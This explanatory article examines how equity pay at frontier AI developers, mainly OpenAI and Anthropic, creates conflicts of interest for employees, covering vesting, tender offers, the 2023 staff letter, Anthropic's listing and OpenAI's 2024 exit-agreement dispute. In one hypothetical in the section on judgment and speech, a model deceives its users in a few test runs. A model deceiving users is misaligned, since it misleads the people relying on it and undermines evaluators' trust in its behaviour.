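# Equity pay at frontier AI companies as a conflict of interest for employees

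## How AI companies pay staff in shares, and why this is a conflict of interest

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, pay their staff in both salary and equity, meaning shares or rights whose value follows the shares. At OpenAI and Anthropic, equity has grown so valuable that it is probably most of what many employees own. Some of these employees test new models for dangerous abilities or advise on whether to release them, and many others see enough of the work to form their own view of its safety. They have a conflict of interest because their own wealth may shrink if they conclude that a model is unsafe and the company or the public acts on that conclusion.

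### What an employee receives

In an equity grant, a company promises an employee a number of shares, or rights to shares, usually when they join and often again in later years. The employee comes to own them in instalments under a vesting schedule, which usually lasts four years at American technology companies. Many schedules start with a cliff, a minimum time in the job before any equity vests.

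Suppose an employee has a $2 million grant that vests over four years, with a one-year cliff. If they leave after eleven months, they get nothing. If they leave after eighteen months, they keep three-eighths of the grant, or $750,000, and lose the remaining $1.25 million. This loss is called forfeiture, a term that also covers a company cancelling equity for other reasons. Competition for researchers has led some companies to relax the cliff. Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee* mentions that OpenAI scrapped a six-month wait before equity vests. New grants each year have the opposite effect, because an employee who receives them always has unvested equity to lose.

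Equity grants can take several forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at the exercise price, which the company sets on the day of the grant. The holder gains only if the share price rises above the exercise price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, so when the shares first went on sale at $83, the average option carried a gain of about $80. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share at no charge once the unit vests. Private companies often add a second condition, such as a stock market listing, before they deliver the share.

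OpenAI used to give staff its own instrument, profit participation units (PPUs), instead of shares. Each PPU was a claim on future profits. At the time, a nonprofit controlled the company that held OpenAI's business, and that company capped investors' returns. Employees held PPUs during the 2024 dispute over exit agreements, before OpenAI moved to ordinary stock when it reorganised in 2025.

Staff of a company listed on a stock exchange can sell their vested shares within minutes on most days. Staff of a private company generally have contracts that forbid them to transfer shares without the company's consent. Their main chance to raise cash is a tender offer, a sale that the company organises for chosen buyers at a set price. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the sum that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at US$14 billion. Staff with options must also pay to exercise them, and may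 owe tax on the gain before they can sell the shares. A listing removes most of these obstacles once the lock-up, the period in which existing holders may not sell, has ended.

### What makes this a conflict of interest

In 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson published an influential account of conflicts of interest among doctors and medical researchers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He defined a professional's primary interest as what their judgment is supposed to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study, and a secondary interest as anything else they stand to gain, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to distort judgment about the primary one. Thompson did not think secondary interests were normally improper, since doctors have to earn a living, but he thought they became a problem when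 they weighed more in a decision than they should.

The definition refers to conditions that tend to influence judgment, so it applies whether or not they do so in a given case. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict of interest even if the ruling is fair. Outsiders cannot tell whether the shares influenced the judge, so courts and hospitals make rules about circumstances rather than motives. Saying that an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic has a conflict of interest therefore describes how that person is paid and does not accuse them of bad faith.

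The philosopher Michael Davis says a person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on that person to exercise judgment for them, and the person has an interest that tends to make the judgment less reliable than it would normally be. Judgment here means making decisions that can't be reduced to following rules. Davis counts loyalties and emotions as interests alongside money, so AI company staff would have some conflict even without shares. They have friends on the teams whose work they assess, and many joined because they believe in what the company is doing. Salaries matter too, since people want to keep their jobs, but the value of shares, unlike a salary, may depend on whether the next model ships on time.

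Davis's first condition raises the question of for whom an AI company's employee exercises judgment. If the answer is the employer, and the employer wants a high share price, then equity removes a conflict of interest instead of creating one. The standard economic case for paying staff in shares is that an employee who owns part of the business has a reason to do what is good for it. Equity creates a conflict only if the employee also owes something to people outside the company.

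Anthropic's legal form is part of the reason equity pay creates a conflict of interest there. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Employees who help strike that balance are judging partly on the public's behalf while sharing the stockholders' financial interests. The conflict is strongest for people who evaluate models or approve releases. It is much weaker for sales staff, who would fill about 120 of the more than 600 vacancies that Fore counted on the company's site in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*.

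Shares can also give staff a reason to care about safety, especially those with large holdings, because a disaster traced to one company's model could make its shares worthless. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much damage others suffer, and people who have already sold lose nothing. Equity therefore gives staff much less motive to worry about harms that fall mainly on other people or arrive years later than about accidents that would hurt the company. It also gives them a motive to doubt warnings that would be expensive to act on.

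Anthropic seems to regard the problem as real. It reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Fore quotes one candidate who said, "I would not be happy if the stock went to 0", but who also spoke of wanting to remain ethical. Few honest people would probably answer differently. The question may screen out applicants who care about little besides money, but the company cannot learn from it how the people it hires will interpret an ambiguous test result once their shares have vested.

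### Judgment and speech

Equity can do harm by changing what employees believe and what they are willing to say.

Suppose a safety researcher who holds several million dollars in shares finds that a new model deceives its users in three out of a hundred test runs. The model may have a tendency to deceive, or it may have been responding to a flaw in the test. The evidence fits both explanations, but accepting the first would delay a launch that investors are waiting for. After thinking it over, the researcher sincerely concludes that the test was at fault. Psychologists call this self-serving bias, the tendency to reach, in good faith, the conclusion that benefits oneself. The shares have affected the researcher's judgment, even though the report says exactly what the researcher believes.

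Now suppose a colleague looks at the same three runs and decides the danger is real, but keeps quiet because a large block of their equity vests in the spring and they expect to lose their job if they argue about it publicly. Here the equity affects what the colleague says, so nobody else benefits from their sound belief.

The difference matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A legal right to report concerns without losing equity would help the colleague but not the researcher, who has no concern to report. An anonymous survey might reveal the colleague's view, but the researcher would give the same mistaken answer as in public. The effect on judgment is also much harder to prove in any single case, since a biased conclusion looks like an honest mistake to outsiders, and often to the person who reached it.

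### Why outsiders depend on these employees

Employees in many industries own shares in their employer, but this matters more to outsiders at frontier AI developers, because outsiders have so few other ways to find out what they need to know. Employees work with models for weeks or months before the public can use them, and with some models that the company never releases. They run many of the tests on which a company bases its statements about risk, and they know which tests it dropped or rushed. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights this commitment from the original filing. Even so, the people building a new model will usually be the first to notice something wrong with it.

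Staff judgment at Anthropic also has a formal role. Most of the company's board answers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public purpose. The amended filing calls the trustees "financially disinterested". It also creates Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. These shares pay nothing and carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. If so, the filing requires the trustees to be financially disinterested but lets people with a financial stake in the company overrule them.

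### How large the stakes are

Thompson argued that a secondary interest is more likely to sway judgment the more it is worth, and that below some level it hardly matters. For example, a hospital need not worry about a doctor accepting a free pen. Employees' shares at OpenAI and Anthropic are worth far more than any such threshold.

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis reported by Fortune (2026). NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, a post by an American organisation that studies employee ownership, puts this at about 4.5 times the inflation-adjusted figure Google disclosed for 2003, shortly before it went public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* gives the spending as 46.2 per cent of revenue at OpenAI, compared with 14.6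 per cent at Google and 5.9 per cent at Facebook before those companies went public. These figures are accounting costs for a single year, and what employees eventually receive depends on how the share price changes afterwards.

OpenAI paid its British staff mostly in shares in 2025. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people that year and spent £258 million on them. Of that, £87 million went on salaries and £168 million on shares, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. The average employee received nearly £800,000 in salary and about £1.5 million in equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held no equity as of February 2026, according to Fortune, so his employees had a more direct stake in the share price than he did.

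Anthropic's figures instead cover everything its staff have accumulated. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. Besides the 1.8 billion options, employees held over 1.1 billion other awards. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, values all of these at an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Fore's article of 1 November still gave the headcount as "more than 2,500", which would roughly double the average. The figure of 5,300 is the better one to use because Cameron dates it to 30 September and gives it beside numbers from the company's registration filings.

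The average also overstates what the typical employee holds. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had holdings above $10 million and that 600 early ones had more than $100 million. If that is about right, the median employee has about $10 million, a quarter of the mean or less. Some of the awards probably belong to people who have left, and some have yet to vest. Even allowing for this, employees have a very large stake in the share price. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, an average gain of nearly $8 million per employee.

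Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports from the original prospectus that Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, the class that the public can buy. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth $19.9 billion. Every $1 change in the share price changes that value by $240 million, though the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent of the company, while Lichtenberg's share counts imply closer to 1.4 per cent. Even a stake that small is a fortune in a company worth $1.5 trillion, and its dollar value matters more to the holder than the percentage.

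Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta also hold equity, some of them a great deal, but in companies with other large sources of income. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in over $100 billion in a single quarter of 2025, most of it from advertising. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and nearly all of it depends on its models. If Google held back a model for three months on safety grounds, Alphabet's shares might dip, but search advertising would still bring in money. The same delay at Anthropic would affect the main thing it sells. A DeepMind employee who raises an alarm therefore puts less of their own wealth at risk, and can sell vested shares on the open market beforehand. However, Google is one of the partners that hold Anthropic's non-voting stock, so a DeepMind researcher with Alphabet shares also indirectly owns a small part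 of a competitor.

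## How vesting, share price and tender offers put a price on criticism

An employee who thinks a model is unsafe can object inside the company, criticise it in public or resign. Equity can make any of these expensive, in several ways. An employee who resigns forfeits any unvested equity. Criticism that worries investors may lower the value of the employee's shares. A private company also decides whether and when staff can sell vested shares.

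### What each choice costs

A hypothetical employee of a listed AI company has 40,000 vested shares, 30,000 unvested shares and $500,000 in other savings. At $83 each, Anthropic's IPO price, the 70,000 shares are worth $5.81 million. The employee's total wealth, ignoring tax, is $6.31 million.

| Event | Cost to the employee | Share of total wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Quits or loses the job | $2,490,000 | 39% |
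| Quits and loses the vested shares too | $5,810,000 | 92% |
| Share price falls by 0.1% | $5,810 | 0.1% |
| Share price halves | $2,905,000 | 46% |

The value of unvested shares somewhat overstates the cost of quitting, because the shares are payment for work the employee has not yet done, and another employer would pay for that work instead. If an employee gave up $2.49 million in unvested shares and a rival offered equity worth $1 million over the same period, the net cost of leaving would be $1.49 million. The net cost is highest when the share price has risen a lot since the grant. A company that promised 30,000 shares when they were worth $10 each was offering $300,000 of pay, and few rivals would replace the $2.49 million those shares are worth now. Some might also hesitate to hire a person who has just denounced their last employer.

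Vesting also rewards delay. If the 30,000 shares vest evenly over two years, each extra month in the job brings 1,250 shares, worth $103,750. An employee who has already decided to resign over safety gains about $311,000 by waiting another three months, and then has the same incentive to wait again. A warning about a model is most useful before the company releases it, so waiting can do nearly as much harm as silence.

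For an employee who wants to stay and criticise the company, the expected loss is the same $2.49 million multiplied by the chance of dismissal. If a critical essay had a one-in-five chance of getting its author dismissed, the expected loss would be about $500,000. The essay's effect on the share price would hardly matter by comparison. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the number of Anthropic shares outstanding at about 13.4 billion, so a fall of 0.1 per cent at $83 would erase $1.1 billion of the company's value. That would be a remarkably large effect for one critic, but this employee would lose less than $6,000, the same as the expected loss from a one-in-430 chance of dismissal. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $88.30 on 20 November, a fall that would have cost the same employee about $621,000.

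A fall of 0.1 per cent would still cost Anthropic's employees $232 million in total, or about $44,000 each on average, if Fore's estimate that they hold $232 billion in equity is right. A critic may care little about their own $5,810 loss but still not want to explain themselves to colleagues.

The share price matters much more in decisions about whether to release or pause a model. A pause that halved the price would cost the invented employee $2.9 million, but only some employees have real influence over whether one happens. If a software engineer's objections raised the chance of a pause by one percentage point, the engineer's expected cost would be about $29,000. If an evaluator's report raised it by about 33 percentage points, the expected cost would be nearly $970,000. The people whose judgment the company relies on most therefore have the strongest financial motive to avoid a pause.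 Through self-serving bias, the share price can also influence employees who never make this calculation.

Companies normally cannot take back vested shares from someone who leaves, so the 92 per cent loss in the table should be rare. But blocking sales can have nearly the same effect, because the owner cannot turn the shares into cash. A private company can do this even to people who left long ago and have no unvested equity to lose. That is why OpenAI's threats to exclude former staff from share sales, which became public in 2024, mattered.

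Each cost therefore affects different choices. Unvested equity discourages employees from resigning or voicing criticism that might get them fired. The share price is more likely to affect what staff believe about a model, especially if they help decide its release, than whether one person speaks out. The company's control over share sales mainly affects what former employees say and what current employees expect to be able to say after they leave.

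How much pressure these sums create depends on how much money a person needs. After quitting, the hypothetical employee would still have $3.82 million, a far safer position than that of most whistleblowers in other industries. A newer colleague might have the same savings and also own 70,000 shares, but with only 5,000 of them vested. That colleague would leave with $915,000 and give up $5.4 million, more than twice what the first employee would lose.

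### Cliffs and new staff

Cliffs make that difference most extreme in the first months of a job. Jacob Coxon, for example, forfeited his whole grant by leaving before the cliff. Under the usual one-year cliff, a new employee granted 70,000 shares worth $83 each would lose all $5.81 million by leaving after eleven months. If the shares vested monthly over four years with no cliff, the same person would keep about 16,000, worth $1.33 million.

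*Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was removing the cliff. xAI reportedly made a similar change in the summer of 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that removing the cliff was meant to encourage new employees to take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received any equity.

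Simo was presumably thinking of ambitious projects that might fail, but the same reasoning applies to a new evaluator who finds an awkward result in their fourth month and wonders whether to press the point. Competition for researchers seems to be the main reason for the change. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, argues that OpenAI has more to fear from missing a talented recruit than from someone who leaves after six months with a large sum. Walker, who studies start-up pay for the equity software firm Carta, doubts that most start-ups will copy the change.

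Removing the cliff only partly protects an employee's independence. In the example, someone who leaves after eleven months without a cliff still gives up $4.48 million of the original grant. The shares they keep may also be hard to sell. In its October 2025 share sale, OpenAI accepted only shares that employees had held for at least two years, so a recruit who owned equity from the first day could still wait two years or more for any cash.

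### How a tender offer works

The company decides whether to hold a tender offer, since staff cannot organise a sale of any size without its consent. It either chooses the buyers, who may be existing or new investors, or buys the shares itself.

The company and the buyers then agree on a price, often based on the latest funding round. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff share sale used the same $350 billion valuation that investors had accepted in a funding round that month, before counting the $30 billion they put in (Gülen, 2026, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*). Employees do not negotiate the price, but they can choose to accept it or keep their shares.

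In a tender offer, the company decides whether former employees can take part, how long a person must have held the shares, and the most that anyone can sell. It sends eligible holders the terms and a deadline. If they offer more shares than the buyers want, the company needs a rule for how many each person can sell. After the deadline, the buyers pay for the shares. Anyone who did not or could not sell waits for another offer, which the company has no general duty to make.

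OpenAI's share sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank in late 2024 shows how these rules can affect former employees. Fortune (2024) reported that holders had until 24 December to decide, and that each could sell up to $10 million of vested stock. If the offer was oversubscribed, current employees would have priority and could still sell the full $10 million, while former employees might have to sell less. The company need not have been hostile to former staff, since it had more reason to please people who still worked for it. Even so, anyone thinking of resigning to speak out could see that they would lose this priority by leaving.

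The next sale, in October 2025, was much larger. More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI had tripled the limit to $30 million a person at investors' request, and about 75 people, roughly an eighth of the sellers, sold that much and took about a third of the money. The American Bazaar reports an average payout of $11 million and a company valuation of $500 billion. Most of the workforce got nothing from the sale, because OpenAI had fewer than 800 employees in late 2023 and anyone who joined later could not meet the two-year rule.

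In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Outside investors such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital had bought the shares in earlier sales. The purchase valued OpenAI at $852 billion, the same as in the funding round it completed in March. Added to the $14 billion that Wilson had counted for OpenAI and Anthropic staff by June, it brings the total to about $21 billion.

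Tender offers reduce the conflict of interest after a sale but increase it beforehand. An employee who sells $10 million of shares has much less to lose if the price falls, and can afford to resign. But when a sale is approaching, staff have a particular reason to avoid trouble until it closes. If a sale were due in October, an employee with a concern in September might well wait until November to raise it. Outsiders would find the delay hard to detect, because the employee would eventually speak.

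Being left out of a sale does not always cost money. OpenAI's valuation rose by 70 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, so an employee who could not sell in the autumn probably did better by keeping the shares, even after dilution from new ones. Exclusion does the most harm to people who need cash for a tax bill or a house, or who expect the price to fall. A critic who thinks their former employer is heading for disaster may well expect that.

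Companies have only partial control over share sales. Javier Avalos, chief executive of the data firm Caplight, told reporters that a company comes under pressure to let staff sell once they have held vested shares for a while. Excluding critics from a sale would also alarm loyal employees whose wealth depended on the company's future goodwill. And some holders get around the restrictions, for example by selling to special purpose vehicles, which pool investors' money to buy one firm's shares. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not let such vehicles buy its stock but that many claim to have some. Some vehicles sign contracts with an authorised shareholder that track the value of the shares, which a company can hardly police. Axios thought Anthropic was unlikely to enforce its restrictions much before its listing, because legal disputes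 could delay it. Employees who used these routes would still risk legal action by the company later.

Anthropic's staff could have sold shares early in 2026, but many chose not to. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described the planned sale in February. Gülen estimated its size at $5 billion to $6 billion, with current and former employees eligible. The sale was complete by April, but TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026) reports that several investors received fewer shares than they wanted because staff had offered too few.

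The simplest explanation is that employees expected a higher price after a listing, as 金融界 suggests. They were right, since Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price in November, counting only shares already outstanding. That was more than three times its value in the staff sale, although part of the increase came from new shares. Some employees may have had personal reasons to hold, such as tax. Whatever the reason, they could have sold some of their shares at a price that would have made many of them rich, and they chose to keep more of their wealth tied to their employer, so company rules were not the only thing keeping them invested.

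Employees' choice to hold or sell their shares is hard to separate from their opinion of the company's safety. Those who think Anthropic is careful and likely to succeed have more reason to hold than colleagues who have doubts. Optimistic staff may therefore end up with the largest stakes over time, even if owning shares does not change anyone's beliefs.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

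OpenAI employees had a tender offer pending when they revolted over the board's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Thrive Capital was then preparing to lead a purchase of employees' equity at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure from early that year. Profit participation units worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have sold for nearly $3 million. Altman's removal put the deal in doubt.

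Three days later, employees published a letter to the board demanding that Altman return and the directors resign. They warned that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had voted to remove Altman. The board agreed to Altman's return late on 21 November, most of its members left, and the sale of equity went ahead early the next year.

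Money explains well why employees signed the letter. If Altman came back, the sale would probably proceed and their units would keep their value, but if he stayed away and half the staff left with him, the units might be worth very little. Signing was also less risky than a threat to resign usually is. The letter committed nobody to leaving, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised OpenAI staff jobs that matched their pay. It was less clear whether Microsoft would make up for lost equity, so the signers still had reason to prefer Altman's return.

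Loyalty also explains why employees signed. Altman had led the company for more than four years, through the launch of ChatGPT, and many employees owed their jobs to him. They also wanted to keep working together, which could have had nothing to do with money, and Microsoft's offer let them promise to do so. Some later told reporters that they had felt pressure from colleagues to sign and did not really want to work for Microsoft.

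The signers mostly gave a different reason, that they did not trust the board. The directors had removed a successful chief executive without warning and would not explain in detail what he had done. The letter also complained that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. An employee with no equity could reasonably have concluded that the directors were not up to the job.

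Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said in 2024 that employees had heard there were only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company. In her view, some wanted the money from the tender offer, others cared about their teams, and many were afraid to oppose Altman. Toner had an obvious interest in showing that the letter did not reflect a free judgment of the board's decision, but her explanation does not depend on anyone being insincere.

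These explanations are hard to tell apart because greed, friendship and contempt for the board each gave employees a reason to want Altman back and the company intact, and so to sign. Over 90 per cent of staff signed, which leaves little variation to study. The high rate among recent recruits, who had little or nothing vested to sell, is evidence against the idea that people signed only to protect the imminent sale. But it does not rule out money as a motive, because recruits also held unvested units whose value depended on the company surviving.

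Better evidence would come from comparing employees with different financial stakes. It would suggest money mattered if those who stood to make millions in the sale signed within minutes, while equally senior colleagues with little equity took a day to decide. So would a similar gap between employees who had planned to sell and those who had planned to hold. Researchers would need the order of signatures and each person's holdings, and OpenAI has published neither. Without that data, the most likely reading is that money was one of several motives, and nobody can say how many employees would have acted differently without it.

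The episode also gives little evidence about whether equity made staff ignore a danger from AI. Emmett Shear, who served briefly as interim chief executive, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Employees therefore had no particular warning to accept or reject. The letter does show how much a board risks by making a decision that threatens employees' wealth just before a sale. Even if the directors had acted on a sound safety concern, they would have needed staff support to keep the company running, and the staff would have had a large financial reason to withhold it.

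### What a stock market listing changes

With its listing in November 2026, Anthropic began to lose control over when holders could sell their shares. It chose a staggered schedule over a traditional lock-up, which stops existing holders from selling for about 180 days and then frees them all at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports from the filing of 10 November that current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell some shares from the first day of trading. Together they could sell up to about 316 million shares, with a cap of 10 per cent of what the group had locked up.

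This release was earlier than usual. According to *Shares eligible for future sale*, a model prospectus text from the law firm Cooley, holders of shares issued as pay under a common exemption must wait 90 days after the prospectus before using that exemption to sell. A lock-up can extend the wait, and companies can shorten the 90 days by registering the shares. If Anthropic divided the first allowance evenly, the hypothetical employee could sell 7,000 shares immediately, for $581,000 at the offer price. The value of the other 63,000 shares, including those already vested, would keep changing with the share price for months.

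The later releases also include investors' shares. According to MarketWatch, 303 million shares are due to be released on each of 15 December and 5 January, and 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. About 1.7 billion more follow shortly after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, with further releases after later earnings reports. SpaceX also staggered its releases, and the first more than doubled the number of shares trading publicly, according to the Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

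Companies mainly stagger share releases to avoid a flood of shares on one day, but this also affects employees' motives. With a single release date, an employee's whole fortune may depend on the price that week, and a damaging revelation just beforehand could be ruinous. If the shares are released on a dozen dates instead, less depends on each one, so an employee gains less by keeping quiet until the next. However, another date is nearly always coming up, so some incentive to keep quiet usually remains.

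Former employees gain the most from a listing. Anthropic's first release treated them like current staff, whereas OpenAI's 2024 sale put them behind current staff. Once the lock-up ends, they can sell through a broker without the company's permission, so the company cannot exclude critics. OpenAI's employees cannot yet do this. 李, in *IPO前再套现*, reports that OpenAI confidentially submitted a prospectus to American regulators in June 2026 but had announced no listing date by August.

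Current employees gain less. Their unvested shares still depend on staying in the job, and they can now see the value of those shares throughout the trading day. At a private company, the price changes only when there is a funding round or a staff sale, so an employee who publishes a criticism will probably never learn whether it affected the valuation. At a listed company, the critic and their colleagues can check the share price an hour later, and may blame the criticism for a fall that had other causes. Checking the price every morning could also make staff think of safety news as financial news, though this is a guess, and the listing is too recent to have tested it.

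Under American insider-trading law, an employee who learns of a serious, undisclosed flaw in a model generally cannot sell shares based on that knowledge until the company discloses the flaw or it stops being important to investors. If the company announces the flaw and the share price drops, the employee bears the full loss. The law rightly protects the buyers of the shares, but it also means that an evaluator who finds something alarming has to keep their stake while deciding how hard to push for disclosure.

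Preset trading plans partly solve this problem. Under SEC Rule 10b5-1, an employee who has no inside information can instruct a broker to sell fixed amounts on fixed dates or at fixed prices. The sales can go ahead even if the employee later learns something important. Usually only top executives and certain finance and legal staff use such plans, but Reuters reported in July 2026, citing The Information, that Anthropic was considering making all employees sell this way.

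A prearranged trading plan eases the conflict of interest mainly by steadily reducing an employee's stake without any further decision. Someone whose broker sells 2,000 shares a month cannot rush to sell before delivering bad news, and colleagues cannot read a sale as a loss of faith in the company. But the employee still gets more for the remaining shares if the price stays high. They also have to set up the plan when they know nothing important that the public does not, and staff who test unreleased models may rarely be in that position.

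## The 2024 OpenAI dispute over exit agreements and vested equity

OpenAI once claimed the power to take back vested equity, which companies normally cannot do. It told employees who resigned that they could keep their vested profit participation units only if they signed a contract that included a lifelong ban on criticising the company. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units. It dropped most of these terms in May 2024, after Vox journalist Kelsey Piper made them public.

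### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI held its staff's equity through a separate company, and former employees gave that company's incorporation documents to Vox. Under those documents, anyone who left OpenAI lost their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days, giving up their right to sue their employer. American companies often ask departing employees for such a release, but they usually offer severance pay in return. OpenAI offered only the units people had already earned.

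The release that OpenAI sent to departing staff contained nondisparagement and secrecy clauses as well as a promise not to sue. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. Signers promised not to make disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This clause had no exception for true statements and no end date. Signers also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it.

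Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damage this caused OpenAI. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion at the time, so an essay that lowered its value by 0.1 per cent would have done $80 million of damage. A court would probably not award that much for fair criticism, but a former employee without a lawyer could hardly be sure of that.

Departing staff also had little time to find a lawyer. The incorporation documents allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit paperwork expired after seven. When one person asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "doing things by the book".

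One former employee refused to sign the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new documents in which it no longer threatened to cancel his units but warned that, without his signature, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale it helped to arrange.

### How the terms became public

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike's first statement was just "I resigned." In her first report, published on 17 May, Piper wrote that the exit agreement was why so few former staff explained their departures. She mentioned one exception, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign and believed he had given up his units as a result.

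After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a policy change. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He admitted that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said he was embarrassed by it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had taken them to notice.

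Vox published Piper's second report on 22 May, with the documents and the executives' signatures. OpenAI then went further than Altman had, saying it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also binds the company not to criticise the person who left. Senior people are more likely to negotiate one, and Sutskever reportedly had. *OpenAI Fallout*, a blog post from that month, quotes OpenAI's memo to former employees, in which the company promised not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed the exit agreement.

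Some of the emails to former staff said that OpenAI was "releasing" them from the nondisparagement clause, while others said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. A release is safer for the former employee, because a company can change its intentions. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee then working at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pointed out that her original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether an email was enough. She was probably safe, since in California a written release can be binding even if the other side gets nothing in return.

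### Who knew

The documents prove that OpenAI had the power to cancel vested equity and that its staff used the threat of doing so to get departing employees to sign exit agreements. Nobody has produced a case in which OpenAI carried out the threat. The main dispute is over what the executives knew.

Altman signed the incorporation documents as chief executive on 10 April 2023. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed a letter telling a departing employee in plain language that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the nondisparagement agreement. Piper found it hard to understand how executives could have signed these papers without realising what was going on. Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman knew.

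Altman's signature is weaker evidence that he knew about the clause than Kwon's is. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers and surely leave some unread, while the sentence in Kwon's letter was hard to miss. Altman's denial could also mean that he knew the clause existed but not that staff were using it to pressure people. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses came to be in documents he had signed and got no direct answer. His denial could be true, but he was responsible for the terms either way.

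Kwon's account implies that his team noticed the provision in about April 2024, and Piper says only that one of the emails insisting on a seven-day deadline was sent that spring. If OpenAI sent it after Kwon's team noticed the provision, it was still pressing people to accept terms that it already regarded as a mistake. The switch from threatening to cancel units to threatening to block their sale also suggests that someone at the company had noticed a weakness in the original threat. It is not known who approved the new one.

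### Why an unused threat can still silence people

OpenAI's record of never cancelling vested equity does not show that the threat was harmless. If everyone signs because of a threat, the company never has a reason to carry it out, so a completely effective threat can leave the same record as an empty one.

The pressure to sign depended on what employees believed the company would do when they had to decide. The hypothetical employee in the previous section had vested shares worth $3.32 million. If that employee saw a one-in-ten chance that the company would cancel the shares, refusing to sign would have an expected cost of $332,000 and no financial benefit. Many people would sign even if they thought the company was probably bluffing. Piper reported that most of the former employees gave in.

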